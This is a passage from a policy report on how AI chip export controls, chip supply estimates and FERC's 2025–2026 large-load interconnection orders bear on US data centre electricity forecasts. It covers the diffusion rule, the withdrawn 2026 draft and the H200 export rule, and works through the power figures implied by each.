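London Economics used chips for a different purpose in July 2025, to test whether the utilities' forecasts were possible. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a group that has opposed utilities' plans for new gas plants, paid for the work. The calculation runs backwards from electricity to chips:

1. Add up the data centre forecasts of operators and utilities covering 77% of the US power sector, using the low forecast where there is a range. Demand grows by 57 GW from 2025 to 2030.
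2. Estimate the power each new AI chip needs, including cooling and other equipment. This starts at just over 1,500 watts and rises to about 1,750 watts.
3. Divide the first number by the second. The United States needs an average of 5.8 million chips a year.
4. Estimate world production. It starts from 3.85 million chips in 2023 and reaches 7.9 million in 2030.

World chip production over the six years would be enough for 63 GW of data centres, and meeting the American forecasts would take 90% of it. The United States has less than half of the world's data centre capacity, and other countries want chips as well. London Economics therefore concluded that developers could not build everything in the forecasts.

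The method is sensible, but the estimate of chip production looks much too low. Its growth rates of 7.6% to 19% a year come mostly from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry. AI chips are a fast-growing part of that industry, and manufacturers can move factory capacity to them from other products. The calculation implies that the world made about 4.6 million AI chips in 2024. Berkeley Lab's newer figure for that year is about 5.1 million, even though it excludes custom chips and appears to cover only the United States.

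The 2026 data allow the test to be repeated. If annual shipments rise in a straight line from seven million chips in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, they will total 84 million from 2025 to 2030. At London Economics' average of about 1.63 kW each, those chips would need 137 GW. Many would replace older chips, which might reduce the net growth to around 90 GW, still well above 57 GW. The comparison is rough because the two counts define a chip slightly differently. Even so, a world shortage of chips no longer seems a good reason to dismiss the utilities' forecasts. Duplicate requests are a better reason, and the later cuts at Georgia Power and PJM fit that explanation.

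### Where export policy would enter

Both chip-based methods contain a step at which export policy matters, though neither treats it as something that could change. In simplified form, growth in American demand is

world chip output × US share × facility power per chip.

Export controls mainly affect the US share. At London Economics' figure of 63 GW for the world, every ten percentage points of that share equals 6.3 GW of American demand. The higher production in the 2026 data would raise this to about 14 GW, or more if those data do leave out most chips sold abroad. These are upper limits on the effect, because licensing chips that would otherwise have stayed in a warehouse doesn't change American demand.

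In Berkeley Lab's case with 15% fewer chips, electricity use in 2030 is 71 TWh lower, equivalent to about 16 GW of connections. Smith and colleagues chose 15% partly to allow for chips installed abroad and partly because earlier shipment forecasts had turned out too high. They did not base it on any export rule, and they state that none of their cases models a substantial change in regulation, supply chains or the availability of power. Their shipment data date from before BIS relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026.

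The model leaves out the availability of power, so it counts every chip as installed at a working site. In terms of the earlier formula for installed computing, Berkeley Lab estimates the number of chips delivered, while utilities collect information about the sites developers want to power.

It is unclear whether any grid operator adjusts its forecast for export policy. In PJM, a change in export policy would normally affect the forecast only after a developer got fewer chips and changed its request to the utility, and the utility then submitted a new adjustment, which happens once a year. The Energy Department could in principle speed this up, since it reviews licence applications and funds the Berkeley Lab forecast. But the reviewers work on weapons proliferation, and the forecasters buy their chip data from market research firms.

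### The Energy Department's proposal and FERC's answer

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act to direct FERC to consider new rules for connecting large loads. The proposal was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency asks questions before drafting a regulation. According to FERC, it applied to loads above 20 MW, and its questions included whether grid operators could complete connection studies within 60 days for customers who agreed to cut their use when the grid was short of power. Other questions were whether large customers should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they needed and whether they should get the money back over time.

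FERC received hundreds of comments. In April 2026 it agreed that reform was urgent, and on 18 June it issued separate orders to the six regional operators instead of a national rule. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) explains that FERC thought ordinary rulemaking would be too inefficient. The drawback is that the orders do not cover large areas outside the regional operators, including much of the Southeast. Sorg and Paullin (2026) judged in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC had stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted.

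In its order to PJM, FERC made a preliminary finding that PJM's tariff appears unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory. PJM and its transmission owners had 60 days to defend the tariff or explain how they would fix it. FERC wanted them to address how large customers apply and how PJM studies them, what service flexible customers can get, and how to treat power plants that serve a large load nearby. It also asked for clearer information about upgrade costs, and for a standard agreement for recovering them. PJM had 30 days to report how it would find enough generation.

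FERC suggested defining a large load as a new site with a peak demand of at least 50 MW, connected above 69 kilovolts. The Energy Department had proposed a threshold of 20 MW. At 2.12 kW a chip, 50 MW would power about 24,000 GB300s and 20 MW about 9,400. The new procedures would not cover sites between those sizes, or data centres that share a connection with a power plant, which FERC is handling in another case.

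The June orders did not themselves change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

The original deadline was 17 August. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) reports that five operators had submitted tariff reforms by 19 November. PJM proposed to study new power plants and large loads together and to cut the time from two years to one. It would also ask for money and proof of readiness earlier, to discourage speculative projects (PJM, 2026). *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026), written for an association of corporate electricity buyers,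 some of the companies the changes are meant to help, argues that putting everything into one "mega queue" would slow connections down.

As of early December 2026, FERC had not decided on these proposals. Most of the new rules already in force are ones it approved in other cases. Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, has the most developed rules. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes a process there that aims for a decision on large loads within 90 days. A separate service, which FERC approved in June, lets a large customer connect before the necessary upgrades are complete, but for up to seven years the operator can restrict the customer's supply when the network is full.

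Export licence decisions also have a legal limit of ninety days, so a developer in that region could in theory get both answers in the same quarter. The seven-year wait for a permanent connection is longer than the five-year life that Berkeley Lab assumes for an AI chip, so a data centre could install, use and replace a full generation of chips before the connection was ready. If export policy changed in the meantime and the replacement chips went abroad, the operator might still have time to cancel some of the upgrades.

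### Finding sites with power

In July 2025 the Energy Department estimated that the country would need another 100 GW of peak capacity by 2030, half of it for data centres, according to CIO Dive. Some of this capacity could be built on large sites the department already owns, which have power lines, security and, in some cases, spare land.

RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 17 of these sites, along with two private data centres and three retired power plants. It scored each one on energy supply, the surrounding energy system, other infrastructure, environmental conditions, and governance and community concerns. Most had moderate potential. The highest scores went to Stargate, a private AI campus in Texas, and to two nuclear weapons sites, Pantex in Texas and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri.

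A high score means that conditions are good overall, but a high-scoring site may not have power available. The ranking is therefore more useful for choosing where to build than for deciding whether the US could have powered an exported chip. The Energy Department reviews chip exports because of its work on nuclear weapons, and some of its weapons sites rank among the better American places to install those chips.

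Local opposition can block a data centre even where the grid has room for it. London Economics found that opposition had already delayed or stopped projects by mid-2025, and that some states were reconsidering their tax incentives. A blocked developer may move to another county, which makes the local forecast wrong but leaves national demand unchanged. If enough places refuse, powered sites become scarcer across the country, and exporting chips reduces domestic computing by less because fewer of those chips could have been run at home.

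Grid delays can also leave chips unused. WRI, an environmental research organisation, cites an analysis in which power constraints added 24 to 72 months to data centre construction. A chip that arrives at the start of such a delay could spend much of its useful life in storage.

### Who pays for a wrong forecast

A utility might build lines and a power plant for a data centre, only for the chips meant for it to go abroad. If power is scarce, another customer will probably take the connection and the loss will be small. But if chips are scarce, there may be no other customer, and someone will still have to pay for the lines and the plant.

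London Economics expects most of the cost to fall on the remaining customers where one utility owns both the power plants and the lines. In a competitive market, the power plant's owner takes some of the loss, but customers still pay for the lines. The risk is greatest for small utilities, because a single data centre can be large compared with the rest of their demand. A 200 MW site, now a typical size, uses as much power as 109,000 Georgia households on a hot summer day.

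These costs can last for decades. In the 1970s a group of public utilities in Washington State planned five nuclear plants to meet demand that never came, and finished only one. Some customers in the Pacific Northwest are still paying for the other four, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). The utilities' forecast went wrong after the decade's energy shocks. Planners today face the same risk, and a government decision about exports could also remove part of the demand within months.

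A contract can move the risk to the data centre. In November 2025, FERC approved an agreement between Amazon and PECO, the Philadelphia utility, that covers Amazon's payments for the transmission it needs. In its June order, FERC asked PJM for a standard agreement of this general kind. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order did not address how PJM divides the cost of network upgrades among customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). An agreement protects other customers only if the developer signs it before construction starts and can still pay after losing its chips.

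If planners build too little and the chips stay, the data centre company has expensive equipment it cannot use, and the utility loses a customer if the company goes elsewhere. The US keeps the training capacity if the company moves to another state, but a move abroad takes away computing that export policy may have been trying to keep. Households can also lose when demand grows faster than supply, and PJM says a shortfall in new generation is already pushing up prices in its region.

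London Economics recommends building mainly for customers who have made firm commitments. This is good advice for protecting household bills, which was the firm's concern, but it leaves out the national value of training capacity. A state commission also has little reason to give that value much weight. Its job is to keep service reliable and rates fair within the state, and approving construction for less certain demand would make local customers bear the financial risk of a federal technology policy.

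In an unusual filing at FERC in October 2026, the Energy Department argued that continuously tracking whether each project starts, shrinks, is delayed or is cancelled would help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible for it (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). An Ohio utility would then learn that a campus was a year late, but unless the system also recorded chip deliveries, the utility would not learn that the chips had gone to the Gulf or whether the next shipment was likely to go there too.

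## Rules on where chips may be installed: the 2025 diffusion rule and the 2026 draft

Licensing officials usually decide on one chip sale at a time, so grid planners have little idea how many chips will go abroad over the next few years. The Biden administration tried to set the quantities in advance on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, when BIS issued what became known as the diffusion rule. It limited how much computing power companies could install in most foreign countries. The next day President Biden signed an executive order to get AI data centres and new power plants built on federal land. The Trump administration had abandoned both the rule and the order by the end of July. In early 2026 it drafted a replacement for the rule, then withdrew the draft about two weeks after sending it for review.

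### Three groups of countries

The diffusion rule came out of a slow negotiation. In 2023 the United States began requiring licences for chip exports to several countries besides China, including the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company G42 got its chips after months of talks, in which it agreed to divest from Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), officials found this process too cumbersome to repeat for every buyer and wanted a standard one.

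The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, then eased the requirement for some countries. Companies based in 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified how they would use them. BIS kept its presumption of denial for China and the other countries under US arms embargoes, and for Macau. All other countries were in a middle group, with a cap on each country. This group included India, the Gulf states and 19 NATO members, such as Portugal.

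BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Each country in the middle group could receive up to 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027. The White House described this as 50,000 advanced chips, or 15,800 TPP each, about the same as an H100 or H200. BIS would presume approval for licences up to the cap and refuse them after that.

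Two kinds of purchase did not count towards the cap. A buyer could receive about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, and data centre operators could apply to become "validated end users", accepting strict security rules and reporting to BIS in return for much higher limits. The table converts each limit into power demand, using facility power of 1.37 kW per H200.

| Limit | TPP | H200s, approximately | Facility power |
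|---|---|---|---|
| Small purchases, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 2.3 MW |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 69 MW |
| Country cap after doubling | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 137 MW |
| National validated end user, per company and country, by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 438 MW |

The last row shows that a country could host more capacity than its national cap suggested. Several validated companies could operate in one country, each with its own allowance, so three of them could have installed over 1.3 GW in a country whose official cap was equivalent to 69 MW.

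BIS calculated the company allowances from the size of the clusters needed to train the largest AI models, aiming to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the leading edge. The allowance started at about 40,000 chips in early 2025 and rose every quarter until the start of 2027, then stayed level for the rest of that year. The calculation did not include electricity, and a limit set in TPP corresponds to less electricity as chips improve. The basic country cap would need about 42 MW instead of 69 MW if filled with GB300s, based on the earlier comparison of the two chips at 8-bit precision.

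Applicants for chip licences had to attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, so that speculative requests could not use up a country's cap. American utilities have struggled to get that kind of commitment from data centre developers. The licences were generally valid for only one year, which is less time than it takes to build a data centre, so a buyer would have needed either a site well under way before applying or an extension.

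### The offer to double a cap

A country in the middle group could double its chip cap by reaching an agreement with Washington. The White House said these agreements would align the other government's "export control, clean energy, and technology security efforts" with those of the United States. This appears to link a country's cap to its energy policy.

In the regulation itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security made the increase depend on a government's commitment to protect the chips in line with US security interests, and did not mention clean energy. The State and Commerce departments, which were to lead the talks, could still have asked for energy commitments. But a country that offered good security would have met the written condition without an energy plan.

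Doubling the cap would also have had little effect on the grid. It would have allowed another 50,000 chips, or about 69 MW, and the load would have been in the importing country, so a clean energy promise from a country such as Portugal would not have helped US utilities.

### How much computing had to stay at home

The rule's strongest effect on the United States came through its conditions for large cloud companies. A company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could become a "universal" validated end user, with permission to build data centres in most of the world. In return it had to accept limits on where it put its computing:

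- No more than 25% of its total could be outside the United States and the 18 allies.
- No more than 7% could be in any single country outside that group.
- If it was an American company, no more than 50% could be outside the United States.

The company also had to tell BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new data centre. Twice a year, it had to send BIS "and other agencies" a count of its chips at each facility, apparently including those in the United States (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). These reports would have been useful for load forecasting. They could have filled the gap in Berkeley Lab's data on custom chips abroad, because Google and Amazon would have had to report theirs if they had joined and the chips were powerful enough to be covered.

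The rule also gave the Energy Department a role. BIS had consulted it while preparing the policy, and planned to review the caps for later years annually with State, Defense and Energy. Those reviews would have been a much better occasion to discuss electricity than a dispute over one licence, because the four departments would have been deciding on quantities for whole countries, but the rule set no criteria for them.

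### The infrastructure order

Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), dealt with the supply of powered sites. It directed the Defense and Energy departments each to find, if possible, at least three sites on their own land for data centres capable of training leading AI models. The departments had to choose developers by the end of June 2025, with the aim of starting construction by January 2026 and reaching full capacity by the end of 2027. The American Public Power Association described the planned data centres as "gigawatt-scale".

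Developers had to obtain enough new clean generation to cover the data centre's needs hour by hour, and the power had to be deliverable to the site. Hourly matching is much stricter than annual matching. A 1 GW data centre running constantly uses about 8.8 TWh a year, and 4 GW of solar panels with an average output of 25% of their capacity would generate the same amount. But the panels produce nothing at night, so the developer would also need storage or another source, such as nuclear or geothermal power. Developers also had to pay for any transmission the site needed, so that other customers' bills would not rise.

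The timetable looks very hard to meet, because new American power plants take about five years to connect and the order allowed less than three. To save time, officials were to use connections that already existed or were nearly ready. They had to look for clean power projects that had signed a connection agreement but had no buyer, and for fossil fuel plants where a clean generator could share the connection. The Energy Secretary had 120 days to produce a ranked list of underused connection points. The department also had to publish yearly forecasts of transformer supply and demand, with scenarios for AI, and could buy transformers itself to assure manufacturers of demand.

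These requirements mostly applied to federal sites. A company building on private land in Texas or Ohio did not have to follow the hourly matching rule, although some of the order's measures on permits and grid connections would still have helped it.

### Did anyone estimate the power?

Neither the diffusion rule nor the executive order included an estimate of how much electricity the United States would need for the computing that the rule kept at home. In the rule's preamble, BIS estimated that the paperwork would increase by 800 submissions, but gave no figure in megawatts. The executive order described AI's electricity needs as "vast", but its provisions on sites, power and transmission gave no figure for them.

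If all six federal sites had opened with 1 GW each, those 6 GW of domestic capacity would have allowed American companies to own 12 GW of computing worldwide under the 50% limit, assuming the same chips everywhere. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold as of 2025 total about 30 GW. By this rough comparison, the federal sites would have supported a substantial share of the industry at its 2025 size, but a much smaller share if it grew at the rates utilities expect.

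The 50% limit by itself probably wouldn't have required much new American power at first. As the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, most of the world's AI computing was already in the United States, so many companies would have met the limit without changing their plans. The limits on the middle group would have mattered more. If companies had responded to them by installing 100,000 H200s in the United States instead of the Gulf, the chips would have needed 137 MW of American power. But companies could also have sent the chips to Canada or Norway, and BIS did not predict how many would go to each country.

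The executive order did ask for a related study, though it would not necessarily have estimated the effect of the caps. Commerce, in consultation with Defense and Energy, had to report on supply chain risks to American data centres, including both their electronics and the power plants and lines that supply them. The report was due on 13 July 2025. CounselStack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records that President Trump revoked the order ten days later, on 23 July.

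If both policies had survived, the Energy Department would have had a say in how many chips each country could import while also collecting data on spare grid capacity. The first set of caps ran to the end of 2027, which was also the deadline for the federal sites. Officials setting the caps for 2028 could therefore have checked whether the sites had opened, though neither the rule nor the order's grid provisions required them to.

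### Would companies have moved abroad for power?

RAND argued in 2025 that power shortages could push American companies to build their data centres abroad, because a company with chips on order loses money while it waits for a grid connection. If another country can supply power sooner, the company installs the chips there, and the United States loses training capacity even though its export policy has not changed.

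Some on both sides of the diffusion rule accepted at least part of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that American developers "may need to build large clusters" abroad to keep their lead, but did not say why. Oracle, which opposed the rule, said that power and bandwidth determine where data centres go. Neither gave figures on how many projects had moved for lack of power, so the size of the effect is unclear.

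The diffusion rule would have slowed such a move without preventing it. Suppose an American company had 4 GW of AI computing at home and 2 GW abroad, used the same chips everywhere, and couldn't build more in the United States because of grid delays. Under the 50% limit, it could still add 2 GW abroad, bringing its total there to 4 GW. Of its 8 GW worldwide, at most 2 GW could be outside the allied countries, and at most 560 MW in any one non-allied country.

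After that point the company cannot grow abroad unless it also grows at home:

computing abroad ≤ computing in the United States

If a 500 MW campus in Virginia is a year late, the company also has to wait a year before adding another 500 MW in Norway. A grid delay at home would hold back twice as much computing as it would without the rule. This would give large companies a strong reason to pay for American power plants and lines, which the administration presumably wanted. But if money could not speed up the connection, the rule would only reduce how much computing American companies could run.

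The rule also steered companies towards countries where building is slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that data centres take much longer to build in Britain and Germany than in the UAE or the United States. Britain and Germany were in the unrestricted group, while the UAE was in the capped one. This made sense for security, the rule's purpose, but it gave companies short of power at home only limited access to one of the fastest alternatives.

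In the AGORA text, a company's total computing power consists of the chips it owns, whether or not they are running. A company could apparently have got around the limit by keeping unpowered chips in an American warehouse and counting them towards its domestic share. This would have been expensive, at tens of thousands of dollars a chip, but a company whose American sites were behind schedule might have done it unintentionally.

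The limits would have increased American training capacity only if chips, rather than power, were the scarce input. In that case, chips that could not go to the Gulf would have filled empty data halls in the United States. If power was scarce, the chips would have stayed unsold or gone to an ally, and the United States would have gained nothing. The Carnegie Endowment similarly wrote, on the day the rule came out, that it made sense only alongside reforms to American permitting and energy policy. The executive order began those reforms but covered only a handful of sites.

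### Oracle's objections and the replies

The cloud company Oracle objected most loudly to the rule. Eight days before BIS published it, Oracle executive vice-president Glueck (2025) wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that it would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80% and hand that market to China. Glueck did not show the calculation behind the 80% figure. Nvidia also lobbied against the rule. The Carnegie Endowment noted that both companies stood to lose sales, but thought that some of the opposition also rested on a serious strategic argument about China.

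The administration answered that China had too few chips to export. Chinese companies were still smuggling and stockpiling foreign chips for their own use, and Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its advanced chips. Officials accepted that this advantage could shrink as Chinese factories improved. The argument therefore supported the rule for a few years at most, which is consistent with the caps running only through 2027.

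Glueck also argued that most AI chips abroad do harmless work, such as detecting bank fraud, inside ordinary cloud services, and that the limits were too low even for this work. The White House replied, in effect, that the "overwhelming majority" of orders were small enough to need no licence. Both claims could be true, because universities and hospitals place many small orders while a few cloud companies buy most of the chips.

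Glueck also asked whether replacing old chips would use up a country's cap. In the published rule, BIS stopped counting chips that had failed or that their owner had sold or moved elsewhere. This only partly solves the problem, because new chips do more computing. An operator that replaced its H200s with GB300s and kept its power supply the same would use about 63% more of the country's cap, but local grid planners would see no change in the site's demand.

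Glueck thought BIS should focus on the very large data centres, which draw so much power that "you can see them from Mars". A cluster of 100,000 H200s needs about 137 MW, and nobody can connect that much load without the local utility knowing. Export officials looking for undeclared clusters could therefore learn a lot from grid operators, at least in countries willing to share the data. The rule did not require this information.

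Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, praised the rule's approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. The House committee on competition with China had also urged the administration to go ahead with it. These supporters were mainly concerned with keeping control of a powerful technology, and Glueck with lost sales. Electricity came up mostly as a reason companies could not easily change where they build.

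### The end of both policies

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the diffusion rule. Shortly before then, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The caps never restricted a sale, so there is no evidence of how they would have affected American electricity demand.

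The infrastructure order lasted until 23 July. Its replacement, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, directed the Commerce Secretary to arrange financial support for data centre projects, possibly including loans, grants and tax incentives. This gave the department that licenses chip exports a role in funding American data centres, but the section that created the support did not mention export licences.

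### The 2026 draft

The promised replacement reached other agencies for review in late February 2026. Alper and Nellis, who saw a document describing it, reported for Reuters on 5 March that officials were considering requirements that rose with the number of chips:

| Chips | Requirement under consideration |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | Possibly a licence, unless the seller monitored the chips and the buyer used software to stop them being linked into a cluster |
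| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by US export control officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

The 2025 Biden rule had left allies such as Japan and Britain almost exempt, but under the 2026 draft their companies would need permission too. Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the draft rule could help stop chips reaching China. But he thought the licence requirements were too broad, and worried that the administration wanted to use them to bargain with allies.

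The Commerce Department said it wanted to build on its deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States. A general rule would then have included matched investment, the condition that a foreign chip buyer also pays for data centres in the exporting country.

Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March. The official notice gave no explanation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official said that it had only ever been a draft and that the discussions were preliminary. In Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, a former official suggested that the draft was withdrawn because people within the administration disagreed about how to balance AI leadership and security.

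### The load from matched investment

The reported draft did not specify how much a buyer would have to invest. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that the ratio was one for one, so that a buyer of 200,000 chips had to pay for American data centres holding another 200,000 of the same kind. The added American load would then be 424 MW with GB300s, as in the earlier calculation for an order of that size, or 274 MW with H200s. The ratio matters as much as the chip:

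| American chips per exported chip (assumed) | H200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 137 MW | 212 MW |
| One | 274 MW | 424 MW |
| Two | 548 MW | 848 MW |

Epoch AI's higher allowance for cooling and other equipment would raise the one-for-one figure for GB300s to about 680 MW. Even the lower figure, 424 MW, is more than eight times the 50 MW at which FERC suggested treating a site as a large load. But 424 MW is only about 1.4% of the 30 GW of data centre growth that PJM forecast for 2024 to 2030, so the whole region could absorb one such deal fairly easily. Ten such deals would add more than 4 GW, and a single utility might have to serve several of them.

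These are upper estimates for each ratio, because an investment does not always create new demand. A foreign fund could meet the condition by buying a stake in an American data centre that someone was going to build anyway. A buyer might be able to choose security guarantees instead, which would add no load. A utility could not tell from the rule which of these to expect.

Matching would not necessarily add to American computing, either. The foreign buyer would need 200,000 chips for its own country and another 200,000 for the American site. The chips for the American site would come from the same limited supply as everyone else's when chips are scarce, and the site would compete with domestic projects for grid connections when power is scarce. The buyer's investment would shorten only some of the waits for chips and power.

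The exported chips could also arrive long before the matching American site was ready, since getting a licence usually takes much less time than building a data centre. Unless the licence set a deadline for that site or released the chips in stages, the buyer could be using them abroad while the site was still waiting for a power transformer.

The threshold could change which chips companies buy, because the 2026 draft reportedly counted chips, while the Biden caps counted computing performance. A buyer could stay just under 200,000 chips to avoid the investment condition and choose the most powerful model available. By the earlier figures, a GB300 does about two and a half times as much computing as an H200 and uses about one and a half times as much power, but each would count as one chip.

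A matching condition would help the American grid more if it also required the investor to bring new generation. Biden's infrastructure order required this of developers on federal land, and an export licence could have included the same clause. For a 424 MW site, the buyer would have to pay for enough new power to cover that load in every hour and would face the usual long wait to connect a new power plant.

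## The 2026 H200 rule and its test of domestic chip supply

The withdrawn draft would have tied the largest chip exports to new data centres in the United States, but a rule already in force ties some exports to American chip supply. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, provided the exporter certifies that American buyers will not go short of chips as a result. The exporter does not have to show that those buyers have the electricity to run the chips.

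BIS put the rule into force on the day it was published, without asking for public comment, because the law exempts export controls from the usual rulemaking procedure.

### What an exporter has to certify

The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X both qualify. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so BIS still reviews applications to export it to China with a presumption of denial.

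Only exports from the United States qualify under the rule. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must first be shipped to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests a sample from each shipment. BIS keeps its presumption of denial for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China.

Several of the certifications concern American supply. Allowing for normal lead times, the sale must not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States for any of the exporter's advanced chips, including the model it wants to sell. Making the exported chips must not use factory capacity that would otherwise have produced similar or better chips for American users. Measured in TPP, total exports of the model to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States since the model went on sale.

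The 50% cap is the easiest of these to quantify. The Institute for Progress (IFP) study *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that about half of the 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2025 were H200s, and that three-quarters of those went to American sites. Half of that American share, about 787,500 chips, could go to China under the cap, where they would need 1.08 GW at 1.37 kW each. Nvidia does not publish sales by model, so IFP allows for a limit of up to one million. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million by January.

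The export cap depends on past sales, not on how scarce chips are now. An H200 that an American customer bought in 2024 still adds half a chip to the cap in late 2026. Because American customers have mostly moved to newer models, the cap will hardly grow.

Applicants must also report the chip's peak power draw at full performance. BIS probably wants this figure to identify the chip and catch altered versions, since it is listed with memory capacity and bandwidth, and exporters must explain any change in the specifications. The laboratory must confirm the other listed figures but not the power draw.

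The peak power and the number of units shipped to American customers give BIS most of what it needs to estimate the electrical load. By IFP's figures, American sites have about 1.6 million H200s, which would draw roughly 2.2 GW with cooling and other equipment. But no condition in the rule uses the power figure, and BIS does not ask where in the country the chips are or whether they are running.

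The rule therefore protects orders whether or not the buyer can use the chips. Suppose a cloud company has ordered 50,000 B200s for a building in Virginia that will not have electricity for 18 months. An export that delayed the order by three months would break the no-delay condition, even though the chips would have spent those months in a warehouse anyway. A company with a powered, empty hall in Texas gets the same protection, although it would lose three months of computing from the same delay.

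### Diversion from stock and from new production

BIS did not explain how officials should check the certifications, so IFP proposed a method that looks for supply diversion. This occurs when an exporter fills foreign orders with chips from stock that American customers would have bought, or with new chips made using factory capacity that American orders needed. (Export officials also use "diversion" to mean smuggling, which is a different problem.)

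IFP found only weak public evidence of diversion from stock. Recorded sales of Nvidia's H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia then had about 700,000 unsold H200s, while customers were waiting for 3.6 million of its newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and GB300.

Yet H200s already running in data centres were in heavy demand. The median price of renting one rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, even though chips usually get cheaper as they age. IFP treats this as a sign that Americans might want more H200s. Another possible explanation is that a rented H200 already has electricity, unlike one in a warehouse. A company short of power would rather buy newer, more efficient chips.

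Under IFP's definition, an export counts as diversion if even one American customer would have bought the chip at the Chinese price. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 a chip, against $30,000 to $34,000 on American online markets, but some large American customers may pay as little as $17,000. Only Nvidia and its customers know whether any American buyer would have paid the Chinese price, so IFP wants BIS to require order and price data from applicants.

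The evidence on newly made chips is much stronger. IFP asks whether Chinese and American orders need the same manufacturing inputs, whether any of those inputs is scarce, and whether American orders would otherwise have used it. There are three main inputs:

- Processor wafers, the silicon discs that TSMC cuts into processors. Demand for its most advanced wafers was about three times what it could supply in late 2025. It makes the H200 on a slightly older production line, but 85–90% of the equipment is the same, and TSMC is converting older lines to newer processes.
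- High-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips. All three big suppliers had sold their whole output through 2026.
- Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory. TSMC had no spare capacity until at least mid-2026. However, another company, Amkor, reportedly packages most of the H200s meant for China, which eases the pressure here.

The most direct trade-off is in memory, because the H200 and B200 use the same kind of memory stack. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. IFP presents this as a maximum, which assumes that suppliers cannot make any extra memory and that every stack would otherwise have gone into a B200.

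Nvidia reportedly made 250,000 new H200s between early January and early March 2026. By the same ratio, making them could have delayed up to 187,500 B200s. IFP thinks this production probably took capacity from American customers, and wants officials to examine any licence for these H200s.

An exporter cannot really certify all this by itself, because it doesn't know what TSMC would do with a freed production slot. IFP therefore also drafted questions for BIS to put to TSMC and the memory suppliers. One question for applicants is where American buyers would install the chips, and BIS could easily add another about when each site will have power.

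The no-delay condition may be impossible to meet if officials read it literally. IFP notes that the condition covers any advanced chip the exporter sells, including gaming graphics cards, and Nvidia reportedly cancelled its new gaming cards for 2026 because memory was scarce. BIS has granted licences anyway, so it presumably reads the condition less strictly or accepts that exports from stock cause no delay.

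### Separate supply chains?

CSIS's *Export Controls*, a commentary by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, argues that H200 exports do not reduce the supply of chips to American customers. TSMC makes the H200 and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation in 2026, on different production lines and packages them differently, and the two use different generations of memory. Howell concludes that Nvidia has no practical way to shift production from one to the other.

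These differences are real, but the commentary leaves out the B200, which uses the same type of memory stack as the H200. IFP's figure of 75,000 is about the B200, so Howell's argument doesn't apply to it. IFP also accepts that the H200 and Vera Rubin use different finished parts, but claims that suppliers make those parts with much of the same equipment, so the trade-off takes longer to appear.

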